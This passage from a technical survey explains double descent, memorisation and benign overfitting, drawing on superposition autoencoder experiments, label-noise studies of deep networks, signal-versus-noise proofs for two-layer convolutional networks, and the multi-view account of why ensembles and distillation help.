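The regression formulas show how much error comes from fitting noise, but not what a network's hidden units represent while this happens. In an early attempt to find out, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained a very small *autoencoder*, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. They described the work, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, as very preliminary.

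Each input has 10,000 features. A feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten are nonzero at a time. The researchers scaled every input to length 1. The network computes h = Wx, where h has only two hidden units, and outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The same weights W compress the input and expand it again. The researchers trained this network on datasets of many different sizes T.

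When T is small, plotting the weights for individual features gives a messy scatter, but plotting h for the training examples gives T points evenly spaced around a circle. The network has learned a separate direction for each example instead of what the examples have in common.

Two units can store many examples this way because of the ReLU. Two inputs, each with ten active features, have about a 1% chance of sharing one, so a small training set consists of nearly orthogonal vectors. When the network expands the hidden vector of example i, it produces a strong copy of example i and weaker copies of its neighbours on the circle. A negative bias b pushes the weaker copies below zero, where the ReLU removes them. With more examples, the neighbours are closer and their copies are nearly as strong, so the hidden vectors have to be longer to keep them apart. With exactly orthogonal examples and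 unlimited numerical precision, this would work for any T.

When T is large, the picture reverses. Five features form a regular pentagon, the network largely ignores the other 9,995, and the training examples no longer have directions of their own. Henighan and colleagues tracked the change with a number for each example,

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ·hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is hᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples. It measures what share of the hidden space an example has to itself, and equals 2/T when the examples sit evenly on a circle. They used a similar number for features. At small T, examples have the larger shares, and at large T the five features do.

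In between, neither has a large share, and the test loss, averaged over four training sets, has a bump where more data makes the network worse. The bump also appears in networks with more hidden units, and when the number of hidden units grows while the training set stays the same size. Longer training makes the bump larger. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, reduces and eventually removes it, much as the ridge penalty does in regression.

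The original bump was small, with a test loss of about 1.01. Since every input has length 1, a network that always outputs zeros would have a loss of 1. Storing examples therefore didn't help the network on new inputs, and at the bump it did slightly worse than if it had output zeros.

### Replications and repeated examples

Two outside researchers repeated the experiment. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the feature regime began at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and test losses in the middle regime reached 5,000. Neither Jermyn nor the original researchers could find the reason for these differences. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, each ten times as likely to be active, and also found the bump in test loss. It persisted with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU between the layers.

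Jermyn also asked what determines when networks switch from storing examples to learning features. Stronger weight decay did not make the switch happen earlier, though it should have if the cause were that storing examples requires weights too large for weight decay to allow. The number of times each feature appears in the training set was a better predictor. In data of very different sparsity, networks switched once each feature had appeared roughly ten times, although the pattern was less clean with more hidden units.

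In a further experiment, some examples appeared in the training set several times. Two or three copies made no difference. But in a training set of 30,000, an example with five copies got its own direction, displacing one of the five general features. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no general features. Point-specific and general features can thus occupy the same hidden layer and compete for space in it.

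A rough calculation shows when the network should store a repeated example rather than learn a feature. Suppose there are N features, each active with probability q and with a typical size A. Learning one feature helps on the Tq examples that contain it, for a total benefit of about ATq. Storing an example that appears R times reproduces its Nq active features each time, for a total benefit of about RANq. Storing the example therefore helps more when R exceeds T/N. Jermyn's noisy data agreed fairly well with a threshold of 0.4T/N when T/N was large, but at smaller values the network needed more than T/N copies.

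Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, applied a modified version of the share Dᵢ to a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Most training examples had similar scores. Those with high scores, almost 100 times the typical value, tended to be strange-looking outliers. Olah called the evidence far from conclusive, but was tempted to infer that the network had memorised these outliers.

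### Is storing examples a mistake?

One reader objected that storing examples may not be the less general solution. The same data can be described using 10,000 features, or using T features that are each active in a single example. When T is below 10,000, the second description explains the data equally well with fewer features. It also wastes little shared information, because the examples hardly overlap. Only someone who knows how the experimenters made the data can say that the first description is right.

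The authors replied that only the networks that stored features did better than chance on new inputs. But they accepted that storing examples is a reasonable hypothesis for a network given only its training data, and that other data sources could look the same in small samples yet generalise differently. They based their case for the data model on the intuition that text has a huge number of very rare features, such as particular people or restaurants, and that repeated passages make even a large dataset behave partly like a small one.

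The objection does not affect the experimental results, but it undermines the idea that a network that stores examples has failed to learn an available pattern. It also resembles Feldman's point that a learner cannot distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones.

### Deep networks trained on wrong labels

The peak also appears in deep networks. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced with random ones. Test loss peaked near the smallest width at which the networks could fit every label.

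They then averaged the predictions of many networks, trained by a method that adds random noise to the weights at each step and keeps them from growing too large. The averaged predictions showed no clear peak. The contrast was greatest with entirely random labels, where the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.303. At one width near the peak, the averaged predictions achieved this loss, while single networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they made confident predictions from meaningless labels.

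This fits the regression account, in which the peak occurs because a particular set of label errors pushes the fit far off in a particular direction. But the comparison changes the training method as well as the averaging. Averaging ordinarily trained networks worked less well. With 20% random labels, it took at least 32 networks to stop test error rising between two widths near the peak, and with all labels random, 16 were not enough.

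Cheng and Spiegel say the reason for double descent is still not well understood in full generality. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) likewise reports exact results for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but no complete theory for deep networks.

### Double descent during training

The curve can also appear within a single training run. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, gave 30% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and trained fully connected networks with two, four and six hidden layers. The runs lasted between 100,000 and a million *epochs*, or passes through the training set.

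The largest network went through three phases. For about 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labelled pictures. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000. After that the test loss fell, although the network still fitted the wrong labels well. The other two networks fitted both kinds of label about as closely by the end, but had no second descent. The smallest network's test loss rose as it overfitted, while the middle one's never rose.

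To see how a network could label one picture of a frog correctly and another as a ship, Kubo and colleagues compared the average activity of the hidden units for correctly and wrongly labelled pictures of the same class. The two averages were nearly the same at first but moved apart as the network learned the wrong labels, most of all in the later layers. Gu, Zheng and Aste had already reported in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) that overparameterised networks separate noisy examples from the rest.

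Separation alone does not produce the second descent. Separation began around epoch 1,000, long before test loss started to fall, and the middle network separated to a similar degree. In the largest network, one unit in the second layer also became extremely active at about the time the second descent began. Kubo and colleagues propose that this unit compresses the common patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest to store wrong labels. They did not test this by removing the unit. They call the final state benign overfitting, but a falling test loss does not show that the error is near the best possible.

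### What the peak requires

The error in linear regression has no peak if the model has all the relevant features and the labels have no noise. With s² set to zero, the formulas give an error of zero below the threshold and a smooth rise above it. Missing features have the same effect as label noise. In the autoencoder, where the target is the input itself, the noise comes from the unavoidable error of compressing 10,000 features into two units.

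Random initial weights can also contribute to a peak in test error. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, studied networks with P weights trained on N examples of dimension D. They found that test error can peak twice as N grows. The peak at N = D comes only from label noise, as in linear regression. The peak at N = P also comes from the random initial weights, so it remains when all labels are correct. Averaging or regularisation can suppress the peak at N = P, but has little effect on the one at N = D.

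This may help explain why *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a peak on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, without any deliberately wrong labels. Mistakes in the original labels could also contribute.

None of these curves requires rare but valid examples. In the regression model every example comes from the same distribution, and in the autoencoder all 10,000 features are equally common. Cheng and Spiegel chose at random which labels to change in their network experiments, as did Kubo and colleagues. Label noise or scarce data is enough to produce double descent, so observing it in a network does not show whether the network gains by memorising unusual cases.

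The peak also depends on training without much regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that researchers no longer expect the peak when training includes regularisation or stops early. This may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. However, *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) found it in image generators.

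## Images made of a signal patch and a noise patch

Theorists can write a formula for the weights that training produces in a linear model. A network with non-linear units usually has no such formula, and its final weights depend on the path that gradient descent takes. In 2022, *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced a setting simple enough to prove how the weights change throughout training. Earlier proofs about benign overfitting in networks mostly relied on treating the networks as almost linear, with weights that barely move during training. The data model crudely imitates a photograph, in which only some patches, such as those showing a cat's face, help determine the label.

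### The data and the network

Each input consists of two patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch is yμ, the label y (+1 or −1) times the signal vector μ. The other is the input noise ξ, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction except along μ, where it is zero. A coin toss decides which patch comes first. All labels are correct, and the noise has the same distribution in both classes, an assumption that some later models drop. The signal-to-noise ratio is again |μ|/(σ√d).

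The cluster model added the signal and the noise together, so a classifier received only their sum. Here the network processes them separately, as a convolutional network does with the parts of an image. Such a network applies the same weight vector, called a *filter*, to every patch. This one has m positive filters, whose responses count towards the label +1, and m negative filters, whose responses count towards −1. Its output is

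f(x) = (1/m) Σ₊ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)] − (1/m) Σ₋ [φ(w·x₁) + φ(w·x₂)],

where x₁ and x₂ are the patches and the two sums run over the positive and negative filters w. The sign of f(x) is the prediction. The activation function is φ(z) = max(0, z)^q, with q greater than 2. Like the ReLU, it is zero for negative numbers, but it gets steeper as z grows.

Gradient descent adjusts the filters to reduce the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), averaged over the n training examples. The second-layer weights stay fixed at 1/m and −1/m. The filters start from random Gaussian weights with a small standard deviation σ₀.

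Like the linear classifier, the network can fit every training label from the signal or, when d is larger than n, from the noise alone. Both solutions have near-zero training loss, so the loss does not determine which one training will reach.

### Splitting each filter into signal and noise

The gradient for a filter is always a sum of multiples of μ and of the training examples' noise vectors. After any number of steps, a positive filter therefore has the form

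w = w₀ + γ μ/|μ|² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/|ξᵢ|².

This is the *signal-noise decomposition*. Here w₀ is the filter's random starting value, γ is its signal coefficient, and ρᵢ is its noise coefficient for example i. For a negative filter, the term with μ has a minus sign. Because each vector is divided by its squared length, the filter's response to μ has grown by exactly γ since the start of training, and its response to the noise of example i has grown by about ρᵢ. The second value is approximate because the noise vectors overlap slightly.

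Each filter now has n + 1 changing numbers instead of d. At every step of gradient descent,

γ grows by (τ/nm) |μ|² Σᵢ eᵢ φ′(w·yᵢμ), and

ρᵢ grows by (τ/nm) |ξᵢ|² eᵢ φ′(w·ξᵢ).

Here τ is the step size, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and eᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ f(xᵢ))) measures how badly the network fits example i. At the start, eᵢ is about 1/2, and it is close to zero once the network fits the example confidently. The formula for ρᵢ applies when the example's label matches the filter's sign. Otherwise, ρᵢ falls only until the filter stops responding to that example's noise, so ρᵢ stays small.

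### A race between signal and noise

Every training example contains μ, so many examples update the signal coefficient at each step, while only example i updates ρᵢ. The noise patch has an advantage if it is longer than the signal patch, because both formulas contain the squared length of the patch. A longer patch also produces a larger response from the random starting weights, which helps because φ is steeper where the response is already large.

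To see which coefficient wins, let a be the largest response of any positive filter to μ, and b the largest response to the noise of one positive example. While every eᵢ is still about 1/2, and ignoring constant factors,

da/dt = K|μ|²a^(q−1) and db/dt = K(σ²d/n)b^(q−1),

where K contains the factors that the two equations share. The starting values are about σ₀|μ| for a and σ₀σ√d for b. Each response grows slowly at first and then shoots up. The time until this take-off is roughly the starting value divided by the starting rate of growth, which gives

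1/(Kσ₀^(q−2)|μ|^q) for the signal, and

n/(Kσ₀^(q−2)(σ√d)^q) for the noise.

The time to memorise the noise divided by the time to learn the signal is n·SNR^q. If this ratio is well above 1, the network learns the signal first, and if it is well below 1, it memorises the noise first. Two of the q powers of SNR come from the squared lengths of the patches, and the other q − 2 come from the weights' initial inner products with the patches.

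The slower response hardly grows. For q = 3, the equation for a has the solution a₀/(1 − t/T), where a₀ is the starting value and T the take-off time. The response has only doubled by half the take-off time, and has grown tenfold by 90% of it. If the noise takes eight times as long as the signal to take off, the noise responses have grown by only 14% when the signal takes off. Soon afterwards the network fits every label, each eᵢ drops towards zero, and little gradient remains to change the noise coefficients.

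With q = 3 and 1,000 training examples, an SNR of 0.2 gives n·SNR³ = 8, and the network learns the signal. An SNR of 0.05 gives 0.125, so the network stores the noise, and this time the signal response has grown by only 14%. The training loss approaches zero in both cases. Because the SNR is cubed, making the signal four times weaker has the same effect on the outcome as having 1/64 as many examples.

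### The proof in two stages

The theorem makes this estimate rigorous, with probability at least 1 − 1/d, under conditions on d, m, σ₀ and the step size. If n·SNR^q is larger than a logarithmic factor, the training loss falls below any chosen ε. At least one filter of each sign acquires a signal coefficient of constant size, while no noise coefficient grows much beyond σ₀σ√d, the typical size of the random responses at initialisation. The test loss is then at most 6ε + exp(−n²). If instead 1/(n·SNR^q) is larger than a logarithmic factor, the training loss still falls below ε, but the signal coefficients stay near their initial scale and the test loss is at least 0.1.

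Every coefficient depends on all the others, because eᵢ depends on the output of the whole network, and this makes the proof difficult. The first stage avoids the problem by starting from weights so small that every eᵢ stays between two positive constants until some coefficient reaches a constant size. Replacing the eᵢ by these constants gives separate equations for signal and noise, much like the two above.

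In the second stage the eᵢ shrink, and the proof shows that whichever of the signal and the noise was ahead after the first stage stays ahead. If it was the signal, the proof compares the weights with a reference network that fits the data using only the signal. Each step of gradient descent brings the weights closer to this reference by an amount that depends on the current training loss. Since the initial distance is finite, the sum of the losses over the whole stage is limited, so the average loss becomes small if the stage is long enough. The limit on this sum also limits memorisation. Example i changes its noise coefficient in proportion to eᵢ, which is never larger than the example's loss, and the proof shows that the total change can at most double the largest noise coefficient. If the noise was ahead, the argument is the same, but the reference network is built from the noise vectors.

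The logarithmic factors have a large effect. With 1,000 examples and m = 10, the inequalities in the proof require n·SNR³ to be above a million for the signal result, so the signal patch must be at least ten times as long as the noise patch. For the noise result, n·SNR³ must be below about 1/4,000. The values 8 and 0.125 illustrate the mechanism, but the theorem covers neither.

The half of the theorem on harmful overfitting bounds the test loss, not the test error. A network that gave tiny outputs with the right sign on every new input would have a loss of about 0.69 but make no errors. This is unlikely here, because the responses to a new noise patch are typically larger than those to the signal, but the theorem does not exclude it. Later papers on similar networks proved bounds on the test error.

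### Few examples, and almost no memorisation

The number of examples needed can be far smaller than d. If the signal patch is about as long as the noise patch, SNR is about 1, and the condition on n·SNR^q only requires n to exceed some power of log d, which is a weak requirement because squaring d only doubles log d. So few examples can be enough for much the same reason as with the linear classifier. Every example contains the signal, while the noise in a new input barely overlaps with what the filters have stored. This proof can't avoid some logarithm, because a few of the many random starting responses to noise will be unusually large, and the response to the signal has to overtake them. General-purpose bounds on the generalisation gap shrink roughly like 1/√n, so they guarantee nothing with so few examples.

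This result depends on the signal growing with the dimension. An SNR of 1 means |μ| = σ√d, so the signal has to be much stronger than the noise in any one direction. If |μ| and σ stay fixed while d grows, SNR falls like 1/√d, and n has to grow like d^(q/2). The theorem cannot cover that case because it requires d to be at least of order n⁴.

In the benign case the network hardly memorises anything. All labels are correct, one rule explains them, and the noise coefficients stay near the scale of the random starting weights. By Feldman's definition, the typical memorisation score is close to zero. "Benign overfitting" here means only that the training loss is near zero in a network large enough to fit noise. The paper remarks that adding wrong labels would not change its key message, but the noise coefficients could not all stay small, because the network can fit a wrong label here only by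 using that example's noise.

### Wrong labels and the ordinary ReLU

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) added wrong labels to the model in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. In their version, each label is wrong with a small probability η, in both the training and test data. The noise patch is Gaussian in every direction, including along μ, and the activation function is the ordinary ReLU, max(0, z).

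They proved that gradient descent brings the training loss below any chosen ε, which for small enough ε means that the network fits every label, right or wrong. With constants C₁, C₂ and C₃, the test error then satisfies

error ≤ η + exp(−n|μ|⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)) if n|μ|⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d, and

error ≥ η + 0.1 if n|μ|⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d.

The first case is benign and the second harmful. The quantity n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d) is the one that decided whether the linear classifier worked.

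The ordinary ReLU has slope 1 for any positive response, so a large response grows no faster than a small one. Kou and colleagues show that a filter's signal coefficient stays at about SNR² times the sum of its positive noise coefficients throughout training. The network therefore always learns some signal and memorises noise. Once training has raised each example's noise coefficient to about 1, the signal coefficient is about n·SNR².

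Whether this is enough depends on how strongly the filters respond to the noise in a new input. That response is about √(n/d), as it was for labels stored by adding up noise vectors. Dividing the signal response by this gives

n·SNR² / √(n/d) = √(n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d)),

the square root of the quantity in the theorem. Take the values from the worked example for linear classifiers: n = 100, d = 10,000, |μ| = 5 and σ = 1. Up to constants, a training example gets a response of 1 from its own noise and 0.25 from the signal. A new input gets 0.25 from the signal and about 0.1 of interference from noise. The averaging rule gave the same proportions, with 100, 25 and 10. The network fits its training labels mostly through noise and still classifies new inputs well.

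A mislabelled example pushes the signal coefficient the wrong way, and does so strongly if the network fits it badly. To rule out that a few such examples outweigh the correctly labelled ones, Kou and colleagues extended the balancing argument that Chatterji and Long had used for linear classifiers. They proved that the network's margins yᵢf(xᵢ) on any two training examples never differ by more than a constant. In an experiment with 20 examples, the largest and smallest margins never differed by more than about 6. A gap of 6 can still mean that one example pushes 400 times as strongly as another, so the small gap alone is weak reassurance, but the test error in that experiment did fall to the best possible value.

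The lower bound comes from an argument about small shifts. Below the threshold, there is a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ, such that adding v to a noise patch can change the network's response by several times the signal response. So at least one of the four patches ξ, ξ + v, −ξ and −ξ + v must produce a noise response that outweighs the signal. All four are almost equally likely to do so, because Gaussian noise is symmetric and the small shift hardly changes its distribution. The noise therefore outweighs the signal on at least 22% of new inputs, and on about half of those it favours the wrong class.

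### How the activation function moves the threshold

*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the case between these two, the squared ReLU (q = 2). Each response grows in proportion to its current size, so it grows exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on its starting size. Comparing the growth rates of signal and noise gives the quantity n·SNR². The paper proves that when this quantity is small, gradient descent fits the training data but has a test error of at least 0.24, even though all labels are correct.

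The following table applies the three thresholds to the same data, with n = 100, d = 10,000, |μ| = 5 and σ = 1, which gives an SNR of 0.05. If a value is well above 1, the network should classify new inputs well.

| Activation function | Deciding quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | n·d·SNR⁴, which equals n\|μ\|⁴/(σ⁴d) | 6.25 |
| max(0, z)² | n·SNR² | 0.25 |
| max(0, z)³ | n·SNR³ | 0.0125 |

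The data in all three rows contain enough information for accurate classification, since the linear averaging rule would make about 1% errors on them. A steep activation function increases the difference between how fast the network learns the signal and how fast it learns the noise, which favours the noise when noise patches are much longer than signal patches. Harmful overfitting in the cubed model is therefore partly due to the activation function. Squared and cubed ReLUs are also less common in practice than ordinary ReLUs. Huang and colleagues justify the squared version by arguing that it mimics an ordinary ReLU network in which both layers learn, because that network's output also depends on a product of two sets of weights.

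### Keeping the race open

If the network learns too little of the signal only because the gradient vanishes once it has memorised the noise, then keeping the gradient from vanishing should let it learn more of the signal. Huang and colleagues did this by flipping each training label with a small probability, independently at every step of gradient descent. The labels in the dataset itself are all correct, and a flipped label usually returns to its true value at the next step.

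Both coefficients still grow exponentially at first, and the noise coefficient still reaches a substantial size before the signal coefficient does. Once the network fits example i, a step with the true label raises its noise coefficient only slightly, while a step with the flipped label produces a large error and pushes the coefficient sharply down. These effects balance, so the noise coefficient hovers around a constant. All the examples update the signal coefficient at once, and most have the right label at any given step, so it continues to grow until it dominates. The training loss never approaches zero, but the test error falls to at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant.

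They tested this on data from the model with n = 200, d = 2,000, |μ| = 2 and σ = 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but had poor test accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped at each step, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. n·SNR² was 1.6 in this experiment, so the threshold at which ordinary training begins to work must lie somewhat above 1. In further runs with 100 to 700 examples and an SNR between 0.03 and 0.10, ordinary training failed roughly where SNR was below a multiple of 1/√n, as predicted, and training with flips succeeded over a wider range.

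The flips make training longer, because the signal needs about 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps to catch up as ordinary training needs to fit the labels. An earlier alternative is sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes two gradients at each step to find weights around which the loss stays low. Chen and colleagues proved in 2023 that it can also hold back memorisation in this data model, but their result requires a minimum signal length that does not shrink with the noise.

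Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Flipping labels improved test accuracy at every noise level, and the improvement was larger when the noise was stronger. These results on real photographs fit the race account, but the researchers added much of the noise themselves and did not track separate signal and noise coefficients.

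### A signal that no linear rule can use

In all these versions, a linear classifier could predict the label from the sum of the two patches. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) uses data for which this fails, built from two perpendicular vectors a and b. The signal patch is a + b or −a − b when the true label is +1, and a − b or −a + b when it is −1. The true label therefore depends on whether a and b have the same sign in the signal patch, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The other patch is Gaussian noise perpendicular to both vectors, and each label is wrong with a small probability η.

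Reversing the sign of every number in an input leaves its label unchanged, and the original and the reversed input are equally likely. But a linear rule without a constant term gives opposite answers for these two inputs, so it is right exactly half the time.

A two-layer ReLU network can solve the task because different filters can respond to different versions of the signal. Each positive filter becomes more responsive to whichever of a + b and −a − b it happens to respond to positively at the start. The negative filters do the same with a − b and −a + b. Meng and colleagues proved that the test error has the same threshold as in the linear task, which depends on how n|μ|⁴ compares with σ⁴d, and gave a matching lower bound. Here |μ| is the length of the signal patch, which is the same for all four versions.

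The result holds if the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b is below 1/2, or equivalently if the longer of a and b is less than √3 times as long as the shorter. When a and b differ in length, the signals of the two classes overlap, and examples of one class interfere with what filters learn from the other. The proof guarantees only that one training example affects the filters at most about twice as strongly as another. An overlap below 1/2 keeps the interference smaller than the useful effect even in that worst case.

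A second theorem covers larger overlaps but uses a different scale for the starting weights. It guarantees benign overfitting if |μ|⁴(1 − cos θ)² is above order m²σ⁴d, where θ is the angle between a + b and a − b, and harmful overfitting if |μ|⁴ is below order mσ⁴d. It does not cover cases between these limits.

Meng and colleagues also informally compare the network with kernel methods, which learn a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. Kernel methods need more than d² examples on a related XOR problem, while the network's threshold with |μ| = σ = 1 suggests that slightly more than d would be enough. But the theorem requires d to be larger than n², so it does not apply when n exceeds d, and the comparison remains a conjecture.

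### How many dimensions the proofs need

All these proofs rely on noise vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other, which requires many more dimensions than examples. The table gives the smallest d that each result allows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Several results also require d to exceed n|μ|²/σ².

| Setting | Order of d | With n = 1,000 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubed ReLU, correct labels | m⁴n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
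| Ordinary ReLU with wrong labels, squared ReLU, XOR with small overlap | n² | 10⁶ |

A standard ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 numbers. The first condition requires about 66 billion times as many. With inputs of 150,000 numbers and m = 10, it would allow only one training example. Choosing q above 3 lowers the exponent of m but not that of n, and both exponents grow without limit as q approaches 2.

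The harmful case looks strange in this regime. With d = 10¹⁶ and an SNR of 0.05, the signal vector is five million times as long as the noise's standard deviation in any one direction. The linear averaging rule could classify almost perfectly after a single example, yet according to the argument about the race, a cubed-ReLU network trained on 1,000 examples memorises the noise.

Experiments suggest that the thresholds hold well outside these conditions. Kou and colleagues trained networks with m = 10 on 20 examples, with 10% of labels wrong and 100 to 1,100 dimensions. At d = 100 and |μ| = 5, the training loss went to zero and the test error reached 0.1, the best possible with that many wrong labels. The theorem would need more than 500 dimensions even if every constant and logarithm were 1. Meng and colleagues went further outside their theorem's conditions, with an overlap of 0.8 between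 the classes' signals, 200 dimensions and up to 598 examples, for which n² is about 360,000. When they plotted accuracy against n and σ⁴d/|μ|⁴, the lines of equal accuracy were straight, as a threshold on n|μ|⁴/(σ⁴d) predicts. Both experiments used data generated from the model itself, so they show that the mechanism works with fewer dimensions than the proofs require, but not whether photographs behave this way.

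In *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) reduced the required input dimension to order n, arguing that the usual condition "highly restricts the applicability" of such results. They went back to adding signal and noise together instead of placing them in separate patches, and used a leaky ReLU and the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. Training on this loss stops after finitely many steps. They proved that the final weights are at most a constant factor longer than the shortest linear classifier that gives every training example a margin of 1. This is enough to bound the test error without assuming that the noise vectors are nearly at right angles.

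The inputs have a typical length of about 1, and the result depends on the signal's share of the squared length. Overfitting is benign if this share is above order 1/k, where k is the number of wrong labels, and the test error is at least 1/8 if the share is below order 1/d. When a fixed fraction of labels is wrong and d is a fixed multiple of n, these two thresholds agree up to a constant. The training data must still be linearly separable, which is automatic in this model when d is at least n. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting even this weaker condition, with n = 50,000 training pictures and d = 3,072 numbers in each.

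## Classes with several features, some of them rare

In the models so far, a class has a single signal or, in the XOR version, two interchangeable ones that never appear together. A real class can have several signals that usually appear together. For example, a car is recognisable by its wheels, headlights or windows, and most photographs show all of these, but some angles hide one or more. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) call such data *multi-view* in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Each class has several *features*, which are signals that many but not all of its images show, and any one of them is enough to identify the class.

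The model was proposed to explain a puzzle about *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several networks. Suppose ten copies of a network are trained on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. All ten fit every training label, and their test accuracies are almost equal. Yet averaging their outputs can raise accuracy by five percentage points, so the networks must make different mistakes even though they differ only in their seeds.

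### Training on images with two features

Allen-Zhu and Li's example has two classes, say cars and cats, with two features each. Of the car images, 80% show both wheels and headlights, 10% show only wheels and 10% show only headlights. Each image also contains noise and one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

In a set of 1,000 training images of cars, 900 show wheels and 900 show headlights, so the two features start with equal support. The activation function is again steep, so the network first learns the feature with the larger random starting response. If that feature is the wheels, the network soon fits the 900 images that show them.

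The network then almost stops learning about headlights. As in the race between signal and noise, an image loses its influence on the weights once the network fits it. When the network gives the right label a probability of 0.999, the image has 1/500 of the influence it had at 0.5. The network already labels the 800 images that show both features confidently, so they hardly affect the weights any more, even though they contain headlights. That leaves only 100 of the 900 images with headlights to learn from. The network can fit each of these using the noise in that image alone, and it does so before it learns to use headlights, so their errors vanish too.

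The network reaches 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, because a tenth of new images show only the feature it did not learn. With two classes, it would guess some of these correctly. The full model has many classes, and faint traces of other classes' features lead the network to a wrong answer.

Under Feldman's definition, an image that shows only headlights has a memorisation score of about 0.5. Networks trained with the image always label it correctly, while those trained without it do so only if they happened to learn headlights, as half of them do. Images with both features score near zero.

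### The theorem

The full model has k classes with two features each, and the 2k feature vectors are orthogonal unit vectors. Each image has k² patches. In most images, each feature of the correct class has a total weight of at least 1 across the patches, while a few features of other classes appear with a total weight of at most 0.4. A small share μ of the images are single-view, meaning that one of the correct class's two features is much weaker. The network has two layers, and its activation function is zero for negative inputs, grows as the fourth power of small positive inputs and is linear for larger ones.

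For k classes, the training set has k^1.2/μ images, of which about k^1.2 are single-view. With 100 classes, that is between two and three single-view images per class, so the network has few images left to learn from once it has fitted the rest.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for large enough k, gradient descent fits every training label and reaches a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, with probability close to 1. The seed determines which feature of each class the network learns, but hardly affects how many images it misclassifies. Real networks trained from different seeds also have nearly equal accuracies.

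The number of classes, k, needed for the result to hold can be very large. In the paper's main example, the weaker feature of a single-view image has a weight of about k^(−0.01). With 100 classes this weight is 0.95, so the feature is hardly missing, and the weight falls below 0.1 only with more than 10^100 classes. The proofs allow other parameters, but the result still describes the limit of large k and gives no figures for a dataset like CIFAR-100.

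### Why ensembles and distillation help

If each network learns one of a class's two features at random, the chance that ten networks all miss a given feature is 1 in 1,024. The ensemble therefore responds to nearly every feature. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that its test error is at most 0.001μ, even when the number of networks grows only as a power of log k.

A single network can also represent all the features, but it does not learn them from ordinary labels. In *knowledge distillation*, a new network, the student, learns to match the output probabilities of a trained model, the teacher, on the same training images. If the teacher is an ensemble that has learned every feature, its outputs for a car image with a faint trace of a cat's eye are in proportion to 2 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat". A network that recognises cats only by their ears gives 0 for "cat". To match the ensemble, the student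 has to respond to eyes as well, so it can still learn from an image that it already labels correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the student's test error is also at most 0.001μ.

In *self-distillation*, the teacher is one network with the same architecture as the student. The student learns the teacher's features as well as those its own starting weights favour. These two independent random choices together miss only a quarter of the features, and the theorem gives a test error of at most 0.26μ if the two features of each class are about equally strong.

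### Experiments on photographs

Allen-Zhu and Li trained several sizes of ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network | One network | Average of ten | Trained jointly | Distilled from the average | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38 | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
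| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51 | 84.69 | 81.83 | 83.81 | 83.56 |

"Trained jointly" means that the average of ten networks is trained as one large network (four for ResNet-28-10, because of limited memory). This gives little or no improvement, so the gain from an ensemble does not come from its size. According to the multi-view model, joint training doesn't help because once one part of the network fits an image, the error on that image also vanishes for every other part.

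Results differed for models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of random features. For one such model on CIFAR-10, ensembling raised accuracy from 69.15% for the best single model to 73.29%, and joint training reached 74.71%, but distillation gave only 68.82%. Ensembles of ordinary networks also did not help on artificial Gaussian inputs. When a linear rule generated the labels, the best single network scored 80.3% and the best ensemble 79.6%. Training networks from different seeds is therefore not enough to make an ensemble more accurate, and the benefit depends on the data.

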